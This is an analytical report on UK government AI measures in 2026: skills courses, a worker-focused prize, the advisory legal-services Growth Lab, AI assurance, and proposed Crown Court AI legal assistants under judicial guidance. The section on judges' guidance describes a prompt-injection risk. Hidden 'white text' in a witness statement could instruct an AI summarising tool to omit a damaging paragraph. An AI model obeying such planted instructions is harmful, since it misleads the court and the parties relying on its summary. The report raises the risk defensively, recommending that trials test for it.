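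The Alliance's autumn report does not appear to have come out by early December. Pilots were due before the end of the year, and a final report in summer 2027. On 21 October, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) published the government's own plan for the same sector, the *Digital and Technologies Jobs Plan* (2026), which aims to open more routes into technology jobs, especially for young people. DCMS's *10,000 young people to get foot in the door* (2026) promised 10,000 young people experience in the sector.

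Ministers announced AI bootcamps alongside the Alliance, as a separate scheme. A pilot planned for the summer covered five areas of Lancashire and Greater Manchester. It was for teenagers likely to have no job or course to go to after their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, and everyone who completed the bootcamp would get a paid apprenticeship. Kendall told the summit that the bootcamps would be "rolled out across the country next year", but the press release made this conditional on the pilot's success. Another pilot, due in early 2027, will offer out-of-work 18 to 24-year-olds in the North East at least six months of employment with AI training.

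### The Pro-Worker AI Adoption Prize

The prize is for organisations whose use of AI benefits their workers, for example by giving them new abilities or creating new kinds of job. Businesses, charities and public bodies with at least five UK employees could enter, and workers and unions could nominate them. BIST took over the prize when DSIT closed, as ICAEW's *Prize to recognise worker-focused AI adoption to continue despite government changes* (2026) reported in August. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, gave the deadline as 30 September, but the government later accepted nominations until 7 October.

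Johnson chairs the judges. BIST has also invited Clancy and Milena Mondini, chief executive of the insurer Admiral, which signed the Insights Agreement, to judge. In late November, the UK government's *Pro-Worker AI Adoption Prize* still listed the shortlist and the three winners as forthcoming. Business school professors will then write case studies of the winners, which universities worldwide will be able to use for free. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, will fund the case studies.

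Organisations were asked on the nomination form for evidence that workers had benefited and for details of how those workers had been involved. If the judges check the answers with the workers, the case studies could give other employers practical examples to copy. But the case studies will not show how often AI benefits workers, because prizes go to successful projects.

### 1.7 million courses

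AI Skills Boost is a programme of free courses that the government runs with industry. It aims to give AI skills to 10 million workers, almost a third of the workforce, by 2030, including two million from small and medium-sized firms. In June the UK government reported that people had completed more than 1.7 million courses. Kendall said on the same day that 1.7 million had been "delivered" as of April, which could include courses people started but did not finish.

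The figure is the number of courses taken, not the number of people trained, and some workers may have taken more than one. If each worker had taken only one, the programme would have been 17% of the way to its target. If they had taken two on average, it would have reached 850,000 people, or 8.5% of the target.

The programme started in June 2025, so it had averaged roughly 170,000 courses a month. At that rate, it would reach 10 million people by the end of 2030 only if about nine in ten courses went to new learners. If "by 2030" means by the start of that year, the programme would fall short even if no one took more than one course.

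Finishing a course does not prove that someone can use AI well. The government's June announcements gave no test results and no figures on how many learners went on to use AI at work. Some will have returned to employers that do not use it, since most businesses in the 2025 survey did not. The programme's partners also include technology companies such as IBM, Adobe and HP, which have an interest in training people on their own products.

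To find out whether the courses work, the government would have to count individual learners, test them before and after, and compare them some months later with similar workers who had not taken a course. The Ipsos study of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund does not provide this evidence because it covers a different scheme.

### What say workers get

None of the measures requires employers to give workers a say over AI in their workplaces, although the UK government presented the package as "ensuring workers can have a say". Kendall told the summit that she believed workers should have a say and that employers should be talking to staff and unions about AI. The Insights Agreement does not oblige signatories to consult their staff or show them the data, and the prize can only go to employers that already involve their workers.

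Unions have a role in the new bodies. Clancy co-chairs the Alliance and has been invited to judge the prize, and the Institute has promised to maintain DSIT's existing contacts with unions. This gives unions some influence over research and advice to employers, but none over what individual employers do.

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, asked for more in July. Its consultation response, *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, argued that AI use was widespread but shallow, and had not delivered the promised productivity gains, largely because employers routinely shut workers out of decisions about it. The TUC also warned of job losses among junior staff, more intense work, skills fading when people rely on AI to think for them, and opaque "algorithmic management", in which software allocates work or judges performance.

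The TUC's five-point plan includes a meaningful role for workers and unions in governing AI, updated regulation and stronger collective bargaining rights over new technology. Bargaining would give workers much more than a "say", because an employer can listen to its staff and then do as it likes, but bargaining requires it to negotiate with their union. The argument about productivity is harder to judge, because firms mostly point to other obstacles, but managers may not recognise the harm done by ignoring their staff.

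Workers have some enforceable rights, but these come from older or more general laws. Employers must consult staff representatives before large-scale redundancies, whatever the cause. Data protection rules on automated decisions also apply if an employer lets software alone reject a job applicant or dismiss someone. These rights usually take effect only after the employer has chosen the software and decided what to use it for.

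## The advisory lab for legal services and the checks on AI products

Companies that want to sell AI tools are often unsure which rules apply, and their customers often cannot tell whether the tools work. The June package included a measure for each problem, though neither involves approving products. The advisory AI Growth Lab gives firms joint guidance from several regulators, starting with legal services. The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium aims to build a profession of people who check AI systems.

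### How the lab works

An AI product for lawyers can come under more than one regulator. The government's launch notice, *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, lists four that are taking part in the lab. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors and their firms, the Council for Licensed Conveyancers regulates specialist property lawyers, and the Legal Services Board oversees the legal regulators. The fourth is the data protection regulator, which was the ICO at the time and is now the Information Commission.

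Applications were open from 3 August, the date of the official guidance, *Advisory AI Growth Lab* (2026), to 27 September. Any organisation that was a UK legal entity or had a UK branch could apply, according to the government's grants page, *AI Growth Lab*. Legal Futures' *Legal Services AI Growth Lab opens doors for applications* reported that the MoJ addressed its call to law firms, conveyancing companies and AI developers, and planned to choose around a dozen ideas.

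The MoJ wanted applicants with a regulatory question that was holding their product back. A firm might not know, for example, whether it could use client files in an AI system without breaching confidentiality or legal privilege, which protects communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure. Applicants also had to propose a new use of AI, though not necessarily a new invention, that could make a real difference to firms, consumers or the market. The product had to be developed enough for the firm to benefit from a programme of about nine months, but it did not have to be ready for sale.

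The regulators explain existing requirements to participants and discuss how these apply to the product. Participants receive no money, no "safe harbour" protecting them from penalties, and no letter of comfort, which is a regulator's written reassurance about a firm's plans. A participant that breaks a rule can therefore face the same action as any other firm.

The government gives Garfield.Law as an example of what firms can achieve through such conversations. The firm uses AI to help small and medium-sized businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court, where a lawyer can cost more than the debt is worth. It approached the SRA, worked out what the core rules required and built in controls against inaccurate outputs. It also agreed to monitoring and told users about the service's limits. A regulated solicitor supervises the service and is fully accountable for it. The SRA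 authorised Garfield.Law before the lab existed, so a firm that answers to only one legal regulator may not need the lab.

The case for the lab is stronger where several regulators are involved. In another of the government's examples, a large law firm and a technology company are building a tool that draws on the firm's old client files, including conveyancing and family cases. The firm has read each regulator's guidance on client data but cannot tell how the requirements fit together or how the timing of the regulators' procedures aligns. In the lab, it could ask the SRA, the Council for Licensed Conveyancers and the ICO together, and they would work out a joint answer.

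### Checking a property sale pack

The example ministers publicised most is a tool for conveyancers, the lawyers who handle property sales. A home seller provides a pack of information, which the conveyancer reads for anything that could cause the buyer trouble. The government's *Illustrative use cases for the Legal Services AI Growth Lab* describes a conveyancing firm's concept for an AI tool that would read the pack first and highlight problems or inconsistencies. According to New Law Journal's *AI sandbox launches with legal*, this would take minutes rather than hours.

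If the seller states that the house has had no building work but a plan in the pack shows an extension, the tool would highlight the conflict. The conveyancer would decide what to do, such as asking the seller for more information, warning the buyer immediately or later, or resolving the inconsistency themselves.

The firm wants to use the lab to find ways of showing users why the tool has flagged an issue. It also wants to work out whether and how it can assure them that other common problems, which the tool has not flagged, are absent. This is much harder because a conveyancer can check a flag by opening the document, but would have to reread the whole pack to look for missed problems, which would use up the time saved.

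The firm could run the tool on old packs in which conveyancers had already found the faults. If it caught 95 out of 100 faults, the firm could look at which kinds it missed. The regulators could then explain which checks a conveyancer must still make to meet their professional duties. They would not certify that 95% was good enough, since taking part in the lab does not count as approval.

The government had published this firm's case as an illustration weeks before anyone could apply, but Today's Conveyancer's *DSIT launch AI Growth Lab targeting legal services innovation* described the firm as one of the projects "currently taking part".

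The lab is for products that private legal firms and their suppliers sell or use, and it does not approve court tools. The Crown Court legal assistants will go through separate trials, as SCL's *UK government unveils new AI initiatives for the legal sector* (2026) explains. The lab is easy to confuse with the government's plans for the courts because the MoJ handles the lab's applications and promoted both in the same week.

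### Labs that could relax the rules

Ministers also want a more powerful kind of lab, which needs new legislation. In May they announced a Regulating for Growth Bill in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for a session of Parliament. A government briefing quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons describes live trials in which "existing laws can be modified or suspended".

The government explained the process in July, in *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026). A sandbox is a supervised, time-limited setting for testing a product. Officials would first identify a law that was hindering innovation, and the government would then legislate for a sandbox. Firms would apply, agree safeguards and test their products, sometimes on real customers. Officials would monitor the results and could pause or stop the trial. If the legal change proved safe and effective, the government could propose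 making it permanent.

If a rule required a solicitor to approve every letter an AI debt-recovery service sends, the SRA could use the advisory lab to explain to a legal firm what counts as approval. Under the proposed powers, the government might be able to suspend the requirement for the length of a trial. The July guidance calls the AI version of these sandboxes "the AI Growth Lab", so the name now covers both the advisory scheme, which cannot change the rules, and the planned one, which could.

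Reeves promised in June to legislate for AI Growth Labs in the autumn, according to the policy newsletter *London Tech Week 2026* (2026). The Burnham government kept the plan, and on 7 September its Chancellor, John Healey, committed to having the sandbox powers "ready to deploy next year" (HM Treasury, *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*, 2026). BIST is responsible for the Bill, but it is unclear whether ministers have introduced it to Parliament since then. Until the Bill becomes law, an AI Growth Lab can only advise.

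### Whether sandboxes work

Supporters argue that firms hold back good products because they are unsure what the rules allow. techUK lists regulatory uncertainty among the barriers to AI adoption that firms mention most often. In arguing for the Bill, the government also claimed that sandboxes in Singapore and Canada had increased investors' confidence and brought products to market sooner, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers*.

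The best British evidence comes from finance. Since 2016, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, has run a sandbox in which companies test products on real customers. The FCA reported in a 2017 review that about 90% of firms in the first group had continued towards a wider launch after testing. However, it had selected those firms, and many might have launched anyway. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared firms that entered the sandbox with firms that did not. Those that entered went on to raise about 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by half.

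We can learn little about the legal lab from those results, because the FCA offers firms much more. It can waive or modify some of its own rules, grant a restricted licence for a test and tell a firm in writing that it does not expect to take enforcement action. Any of these would reassure an investor more than a discussion that carries no approval. The capital figures also don't show whether customers got better or safer products.

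A statutory lab would be closer to the FCA's model but riskier for the public, since customers could lose a legal protection during a trial. The government promises to maintain standards and set out protections in advance, but it is less clear how cautious the regulators should be. In June, the Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the Treasury for asking regulators to take more risks without saying how much risk they should accept. Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026) reported the committee's wider finding that departments lacked a "robust plan" for cutting the cost of regulation to business. Regulators who expect the blame if a product goes wrong have good reason to give cautious answers, which would be of little use to firms in either kind of lab.

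The advisory lab's small size is another weakness. If the regulators keep their answers private, about a dozen participants will get a head start and everyone else will be as uncertain as before. techUK supports the labs but warns that badly designed ones could "add another layer of process". It notes that some earlier British sandboxes worked better than others, and wants the labs to address economy-wide obstacles as well as the rules of single sectors.

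### Reactions, and progress since the summer

The regulators involved welcomed the lab. Sarah Rapson, chief executive of the SRA, told the Law Gazette that it would support services that benefit the public and maintain high professional standards. Richard Orpin, chief executive of the Legal Services Board, expected the lab to give firms the clarity to innovate "safely and quickly".

The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, was more guarded. Its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, called for robust safeguards and argued that technology could not replace funding and additional court staff. He was responding to the week's justice announcements as a whole, not to the lab in particular.

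In the launch notice, the government quoted three supportive firms, all possible applicants. One was Farringdon, a law firm built around AI. Its chief operating officer, Sue Bence, wrote that the most exciting opportunities often sit "at the edges of existing regulatory frameworks". The advisory lab can show a firm where the limits of those frameworks are, but it cannot change them.

The government planned to award places on 30 October, start work on 2 November and finish by 30 July 2027. As of early December, neither a list of participants nor the number of firms that applied appears to be public. In June, the government also intended to extend the lab to other sectors later in the year.

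### LawtechUK

Firms that need customers and investors more than regulatory advice can turn to LawtechUK, a programme the MoJ set up in 2019 for legal technology companies. *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* (Rose, 2026) reported on 4 December that the MoJ had confirmed another £3.6 million to fund the programme until March 2029. CodeBase, an Edinburgh start-up incubator, will continue to run it, but without its former partner, Legal Geek.

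The new grant works out at £1.5 million a year, the same rate Lammy had earlier promised. Legal Futures' *Lammy backs LawtechUK for next three years* reported that he promised £4.5 million over three years. The new grant's total is lower because it covers only the 29 months from November 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Lawtech Grant Competition Phase III*.

The grant pays for running the programme, whose aims include helping small law firms adopt technology and making legal help available to people who now go without it. The MoJ also advertised for an unpaid advisory board to oversee the work, with places for founders of legal technology companies. *UK justice ministry recruiting LawtechUK advisory board members* (So, 2026) reported that applicants had to declare conflicts of interest, which the ministry would consider case by case.

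In November, the government told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that it was using AI to widen access to justice, partly through LawtechUK. Rose found that three of the government's four examples were unregulated businesses: the divorce service amicable, the employment law service Valla, and Contend, whose AI assistant explains people's rights and helps them prepare documents. The SRA has authorised the fourth company, Law Fairy. Unregulated businesses can operate legally in England and Wales because only certain kinds of legal work require authorisation. They must still follow data protection and consumer law, but the SRA does not supervise their advice.

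### Who checks the checkers

The conveyancing firm in the government's example also wanted to reassure other firms that might use its tool but lacked the technical knowledge to judge it. This is the purpose of AI assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted. An outside assessor could run the tool on a set of sale packs, count the faults it missed, check whether it did worse on flats than on houses, and report the results to firms considering buying it.

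Assessors come from varied backgrounds and have no recognised qualification. "There's no university course for this", one contributor said in ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from*. A buyer may therefore struggle to tell whether the person who wrote a favourable report was competent.

DSIT convened the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to deal with this, and BCS, the professional body for IT workers, chairs it. BCS's *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly* lists three tasks for the consortium's first year: write a voluntary code of ethics for assessors, develop a framework of the skills they need, and set out what information they need from clients. The code matters because the company that wants a good report may also be paying for it. An assessor may need to see a tool's test results and failure records, for example, and a developer may refuse in order to protect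 trade secrets or personal data.

The consortium does not test or certify AI products, and nobody needs its permission to work as an assessor. techUK expects the consortium's work to lead to a certification scheme, probably starting with AI auditing. That scheme may not certify products either, because BCS's *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* refers to "professional certification", which applies to people. A qualified assessor could still approve a bad tool, though doing so would put their reputation at risk.

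The government has economic reasons for backing the profession. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* cites official estimates that assurance added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and could add £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to AI adoption come down. The forecast is optimistic because it would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years.

techUK leads the consortium's Industry Advisory Group, which speaks for companies that build, buy and use AI. These companies know what information they can realistically hand over, but developers among them also have an interest in keeping assessors' demands modest. The consortium includes civil society groups and independent experts, who could push for more.

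MPs want stronger checks on the most advanced AI models. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the current rules. A voluntary code cannot close that gap, because a company that dislikes scrutiny can decline to hire an assessor.

The consortium's first year runs until about June 2027. Meanwhile, a small firm choosing an AI tool has to rely largely on the seller's claims, its own tests and existing standards. BridgeAI has given some firms free advice on those standards.

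## AI legal assistants for the Crown Court

In June 2026, the UK government promised "AI legal assistants" for the Crown Court, which the Ministry of Justice plans to have developed with legal experts and AI companies. The assistants would help legal professionals with routine casework, including research and case analysis. The ministry hoped they would make the Crown Court more efficient and shorten the time victims wait for a trial.

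The ministry first has to develop the assistants, then test them in "highly controlled environments" with clear standards for safe and ethical use. It will consider them for the courts only if they meet the standard that judges and lawyers require.

The ministry did not specify what it meant by "research and case analysis", which could cover very different jobs. Research might mean finding the leading cases on when a judge can exclude a confession. Case analysis might mean building a timeline from witness statements, phone records and police interviews, or noting where two witnesses contradict each other. It could also mean assessing how strong the prosecution's evidence is, which is much closer to judging the case.

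### What the ministry left out

The June announcement named no supplier, budget, trial courts or start date, and it set no pass mark for the tests. That day, Law Gazette reported that the ministry had yet to confirm the timetable or who would be involved. Officials wanted the technology running as soon as possible but stressed that testing would take priority.

The most important problem is that the ministry promised clear standards but did not publish any. A useful standard would state which tasks the assistant must perform, how many mistakes of each kind it may make, and who grades its answers. If the ministry sets the standard only after seeing the results, it could call almost any trial a success.

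The ministry could do some of the work itself. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* describes the ministry's Justice AI Unit, a team of specialists in AI, ethics, policy and design that is part of a three-year plan for AI in the justice system. The ministry also developed Justice Transcribe in-house. But the promise to work with "leading AI developers" suggests that an outside company will supply at least the underlying model. If so, the contract will need to specify where case files are stored, whether the company can learn from them, and who is responsible when the tool fails.

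The Justice Gap's *Justice Secretary announces plans to integrate AI into Crown Courts* (2026) reported that the government would test the court tools in its AI Growth Lab. The ministry's release does not support this, since it mentions the labs only as a separate measure.

### Who would use the assistants

The ministry described the assistants as support for "legal professionals and staff", but some reports said they were for judges. Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases* reported that judges would receive assistants to help them prepare criminal cases. It also treated the identification of trial-ready cases as part of the same pilot, although the ministry had announced a separate tool for judges to do that.

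Some of the confusion comes from the vague official wording. "Legal professionals" could mean lawyers employed by the courts, prosecutors, defence barristers and solicitors, or even judges. Lammy's remarks at the conference suggested a wide group. According to Law Gazette, he argued that AI could not replace judges, prosecutors or defence lawyers but could "augment that work".

The design depends on who will use the tool. Court staff work for HMCTS, so the ministry could give them a tool much as it gave one to probation officers. Prosecutors mostly work for the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which is independent of the ministry. Defence lawyers are mainly in private practice and hold confidential information that the prosecution must not see. If prosecutors and defence lawyers shared a government system, the ministry would have to keep their files separate and convince defence lawyers that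 it had done so.

An assistant available only to prosecutors could widen the gap between a well-equipped prosecution and a small legal aid firm. One for court staff would avoid that problem but would do less to help lawyers prepare their cases.

### The size of the backlog

The Crown Court had 80,203 unfinished cases at the end of December 2025, a record at the time and about 1% more than three months earlier. The latest official figure, for June 2026, is nearly 81,000, according to The Irish Times' *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash* (2026). The backlog was still growing, but more slowly, rising by fewer than 800 cases, or 1%, in six months.

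In June, The Justice Gap cited reports that courts were already booking some trials into 2030. The assistants are not intended for the magistrates' courts, which handle less serious cases and had another 379,400 unfinished cases at the end of 2025.

Earlier in 2026 the government had already tried to reduce the backlog more directly by removing the cap on Crown Court sitting days, which had limited how many days of hearings it would fund. Andrew Thomas KC, vice-chair of the Criminal Bar Association, pointed out in June that the December figure predated this change, which he expected to help. The June figure is too early to show the change's full effect.

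An assistant would help the court hear more cases only if preparation were delaying them. Suppose it saves a judge two hours of reading before a five-day trial. The trial still needs a courtroom, a judge, barristers and a jury for five days, so the court hears no more cases that week. The judge may instead be better prepared or finish work earlier.

Faster preparation could also save court time. If a lawyer spots missing evidence a month before the trial, the prosecution may have time to supply it, which would avoid losing a court day to a postponement. Some defendants may plead guilty earlier if their lawyers can analyse the evidence sooner. The ministry has not published an estimate of how many court days the assistants could save in these ways.

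In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026), Lady Chief Justice Sue Carr, the most senior judge in England and Wales, described "sustained underinvestment" over many years as the most significant cause of the backlog. She also called for enough long-term funding to support any reforms. An AI research assistant would not address a lack of usable courtrooms or barristers.

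### The judges' guidance on AI

Judges are independent of the government and set their own rules on AI. The current rules are in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (October 2025), which covers judges and their clerks, judicial assistants, legal advisers and other support staff. The guidance would therefore apply even if the ministry gave the AI assistants only to judges' staff.

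Under the guidance, judges are personally responsible for anything produced in their name. They must always read the underlying documents and may not rely on an AI tool to engage with the evidence for them. If clerks or other staff use AI while working for a judge, the judge should discuss it with them and make sure they are managing the risks. Staff who use AI on a laptop supplied by the ministry or HMCTS also need approval from an HMCTS service manager.

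Judges generally do not have to disclose the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. They may use generative AI as a "potentially useful secondary tool" if they follow the guidance. A defendant might therefore never learn that a judge had used an assistant, unless the ministry or the judiciary adopted a stricter rule for such tools.

Judges must treat anything they type into a public chatbot as if they had published it, so they cannot paste in a witness statement or an unpublished medical report. Crown Court files often name sexual offence complainants, whose identities the law protects, so the assistants could only work inside a secure system.

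The guidance recommends AI for summarising long texts, drafting presentations, and handling emails and other administrative work, though judges must check that summaries are accurate. It lists legal research as "not recommended". The judiciary considers AI a poor way to find new information that the user cannot verify independently. AI may help judges recall a case they already know, but they should check the final material against an authoritative legal source.

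The same list includes legal analysis, because the judiciary found in October 2025 that the public chatbots available then did not produce convincing analysis or reasoning. AI models have improved a great deal since, and the finding doesn't necessarily apply to a tool designed for English criminal law.

The judiciary also warns of "white text", which is hidden in a document so that a computer can read it but a person cannot. Someone could add a line in white letters to a statement, instructing an AI tool to leave a damaging paragraph out of its summary. This would be a serious risk for a tool that analyses documents from opposing sides, so the ministry's trials should include files with hidden instructions.

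### The Copilot judges already have

In November 2025, the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, told Parliament that judges had secure versions of Microsoft Copilot, the general AI assistant that MoJ civil servants also use. Her written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Courts: Artificial Intelligence* (2025), added that a data protection impact assessment covered judges' use of it. The judiciary had pointed judges to Microsoft's private Copilot Chat in the previous version of its guidance, in April 2025, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI*.

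A secure version reduces the risk of leaking case material, but even a tool that passes a data protection assessment can give wrong answers, including invented cases. Copilot is also a general product. To justify their cost, the legal assistants will have to do research and analysis noticeably better than the software judges and officials already have.

The government has not offered Parliament its own assessment of AI in the courts. A peer asked for one in December 2025, and the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, referred the House of Lords to the judiciary's policies and guidance. Her answer respected judicial independence but did not address whether the tools work.

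### The position statement of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which adds rules about which tools the judiciary will adopt and how. It commits the judiciary to a "cautious but positive" approach, in which AI may help judges but not take over their decisions, and its use depends on thorough tests and strict safeguards. The statement guides senior judges in their work with the ministry and HMCTS, including on pilots, so it would apply to any assistant that judges or their staff used.

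AI may not decide the outcome of a case or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or use of discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work and remains fully accountable for it.

Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep their data in the UK, have business-grade data protection and have no web access. A steering group chaired by the lead AI judge will examine the legal, ethical, operational and security issues before any new product or use goes ahead. The judiciary will continue to train judges and review its approach as the technology changes and pilots reveal new risks.

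Judges have already begun testing AI tools. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) lists pilots of summarising, transcription, redaction, plain-language writing, administrative work, chronologies and document analysis. The pilots covered how reliable the tools were, how much human checking they needed and how they handled sensitive material. The accounts of the statement give no accuracy figures and don't identify any of these pilots as a trial of the ministry's legal assistants.

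### Whether the assistants fit the rules

The tasks the ministry names, research and case analysis, are worded almost the same as the two that the judiciary's guidance does not recommend using AI for. But the guidance is largely about public chatbots and does not rule out a well-designed tool.

| Possible task | October 2025 guidance | October 2026 statement | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a case the user already knows | Useful, if checked | Judge must verify the output | Good |
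| Find law the user doesn't know | Not recommended where the user cannot verify it | Approved tool with no web access | Possible with a reliable legal database |
| Summarise documents or build a chronology | Summaries useful, if checked | Judges have piloted both | Good |
| Apply the law to the facts | Public chatbots unconvincing | May not displace judicial reasoning | Doubtful |
| Decide which witness to believe | Cannot replace engagement with the evidence | May not displace assessment of evidence | None |

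The ban on web access makes research harder because an AI model's built-in knowledge of the law may be out of date and, the judiciary warns, is often based heavily on American law. The assistant would therefore need a regularly updated collection of English judgments and legislation inside the secure system. It would also need to link each claim to the relevant paragraph so that the user could check it.

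Case analysis is best suited to helping people find information in a large file. In a fraud trial with 3,000 pages of bank records, an assistant could list every payment to the defendant with its date and page number. A clerk could check the list, and the judge could go straight to the disputed payments. If the assistant concluded that the payments showed dishonesty, it would be deciding a question for the jury.

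These limits also reduce the time saved. A judge who must read the documents and verify each output cannot use an AI summary instead of reading them. The assistant could still speed up searching, sorting and writing, and clerks may benefit more than judges.

When prosecutors and defence lawyers use AI for their own clients, they are subject to professional duties of accuracy and confidentiality rather than the judges' guidance. The ministry will therefore need different rules for different users, even if they all have the same software.

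### Fake citations in British courts

Courts in England have already dealt with lawyers who did not check AI research. In the leading ruling, *Ayinde v Haringey*, the High Court considered two cases of fake citations together on 6 June 2025.

One was a claim for £89 million against Qatar National Bank. The claimant's side cited 45 legal authorities, 18 of which did not exist. Other citations were to real judgments that did not contain the quoted words or did not support the argument. The client had done the research using AI tools, and the solicitor had relied on it without checking.

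The other concerned a homeless man's claim against Haringey Council in London. The barrister cited five cases that did not exist and denied using AI to find them. The judges concluded that the barrister had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI.

The court referred the lawyers to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings. It held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official collections of judgments, before relying on them. It also called on the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure lawyers do so.

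The ruling shows how several safeguards can fail at once. The solicitor in the bank case trusted the client's research, much as a busy Crown Court lawyer might trust a government tool. The solicitor could have exposed the invented cases by looking them up. Catching a false description of a real case takes longer, because someone has to read the judgment.

The problem continued despite the ruling and the publicity. Chambers' *Digital explainer when is AI use acceptable for legal matters* describes a 2026 decision by the Upper Tribunal's immigration and asylum chamber, *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, about false information that reached the tribunal through the use of AI. The tribunal had seen a considerable increase in fictitious authorities during 2025. To try to curb the trend, its claim form now requires a statement of truth from the legal representative.

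The rules for other court documents may also become stricter. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended that people declare any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports. The proposal would not directly affect the Crown Court, but criminal courts also have difficulty telling a witness's own words from a chatbot's.

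Carr told a House of Lords committee in June that judges had found submissions from people without lawyers "more helpful" when those people had used AI. Someone who would otherwise have sent a confused letter may now produce a clear argument, but they are less likely than a lawyer to notice if the law in it is wrong.

### How often legal AI tools get the law wrong

To measure how often an AI tool makes up citations, researchers have to give it a set of questions and check every answer. Counting the fake citations that come before judges does not give this rate, because some go unnoticed and lawyers catch others before they reach a court.

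The best-known test of this kind, now old, is *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), in which Magesh, Surani and colleagues put American legal questions to specialist research products in 2024. The products gave false or misleading information in between 17% and 33% of their answers, even though they could search real legal databases. Access to a database makes a tool less likely to invent a case, but the tool can still misstate what a real case decided.

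AI models have improved considerably since that test, so its figures are a poor guide to an assistant built in 2026 or later. No comparable test of current tools on English criminal law appears to be public. The ministry could fill that gap by publishing the results of its own trials.

A low error rate per citation can produce a much higher error rate per research note. Suppose an assistant gets 99% of its citations right and writes notes with ten citations each. If the errors are independent, about one note in ten will contain at least one wrong citation (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10). Someone must still check every note, because nobody knows in advance which ones contain errors.

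Checking citations also takes time. If each citation takes three minutes to check, a note with ten citations needs half an hour. An assistant that saves a lawyer 40 minutes of research would then save only ten minutes overall. The trials should therefore compare how long it takes to produce the same finished, checked work with and without AI.

It is harder to measure what legal research by an AI assistant omits than what it gets wrong. A research note may cite ten genuine cases but omit the recent appeal ruling that changed the law. To test for omissions, the ministry could ask experienced criminal lawyers to write model answers before seeing the assistant's. Testers could then count both the assistant's mistakes and the important cases it left out.

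### What lawyers want from the trials

The Law Society welcomed the plan but asked for more openness than the ministry had offered. Its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, called for any Crown Court pilot to be thoroughly evaluated and for the results to be published, along with AI's wider impact on the justice system. He also repeated that technology could not replace funding and court staff.

The demand for published results deserves support, because outsiders could not check whether the trial was fair from a ministry summary alone. Defence lawyers would need to know what kinds of errors were found, not just the average time saved. In August, Jones (2026) reported in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* that a review of AI in the justice system had found a similar gap. Those running the tools measured operational efficiency, but not whether the tools helped people deal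 with their legal problems.

Useful measures of the assistants' effect would include how many trials went ahead on time, how long victims and defendants waited, and whether the tool's mistakes led to delays or appeals. The ministry could compare courts that used the assistants with similar courts that did not. Otherwise, it might credit AI with an improvement that came from extra sitting days.

The Criminal Bar Association, which represents barristers in criminal cases, was also supportive but worried about cost. Thomas warned the government against "blowing the precious MoJ budget on technology". He pointed to hundreds of millions of pounds wasted on earlier computer projects, and cited the troubled rollout of the Common Platform, a digital system for managing criminal cases, as a recent example.

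Shortly before the announcement, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had raised a similar concern about the government's overall plans for digital services. It found "no clear plan" for achieving the government's vision and, according to The Justice Gap, too little information on how much the promised technology would cost. The ministry likewise announced the assistants without a budget.

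Thomas also wanted judges, barristers, solicitors and investigators to learn the limits of AI. He noted that lawyers and judges had already "come unstuck" by relying on unchecked AI drafts in civil and even criminal work. Training would help, but people who know a tool can be wrong may still check it less carefully after it has been right many times.

When Channel 4 News asked Lammy about the risk of hallucinations, he replied that "it can go wrong" and that this was why piloting was important. He also argued that the ministry had become a place for testing AI with safeguards, and ruled out having AI agents decide cases.

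Carr was "cautiously positive" and saw huge opportunities for efficiency. She described AI as "doing the laundry so that judges can do the art". Both she and Lammy addressed the fear that a machine would replace judges, which was not the professions' main complaint. Neither response addressed the budget or promised to publish an evaluation. On funding, Carr's written response in July was closer to the Law Society's position than to a defence of the government's plan.

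### The position under Alex Norris

Norris inherited the plan when he became Justice Secretary in July. The judiciary had published an update on AI a few days earlier, in its response to Sir Brian Leveson's review of the criminal courts. Senior judges and the criminal justice agencies had agreed on strong guardrails, transparency, strict confidentiality and the principle that AI must assist human decision-making. They were also supporting work on "a range of new AI tools", but the update did not name the legal assistants.

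On 12 October, the government responded to all 180 of Leveson's recommendations. Its press release, *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (Ministry of Justice, 2026), did not mention AI or the assistants. The new technology it promoted was video links for defendants' first court hearings, with £17.4 million of funding. The government also promised up to £5 million for staff to coordinate cases in every Crown Court.

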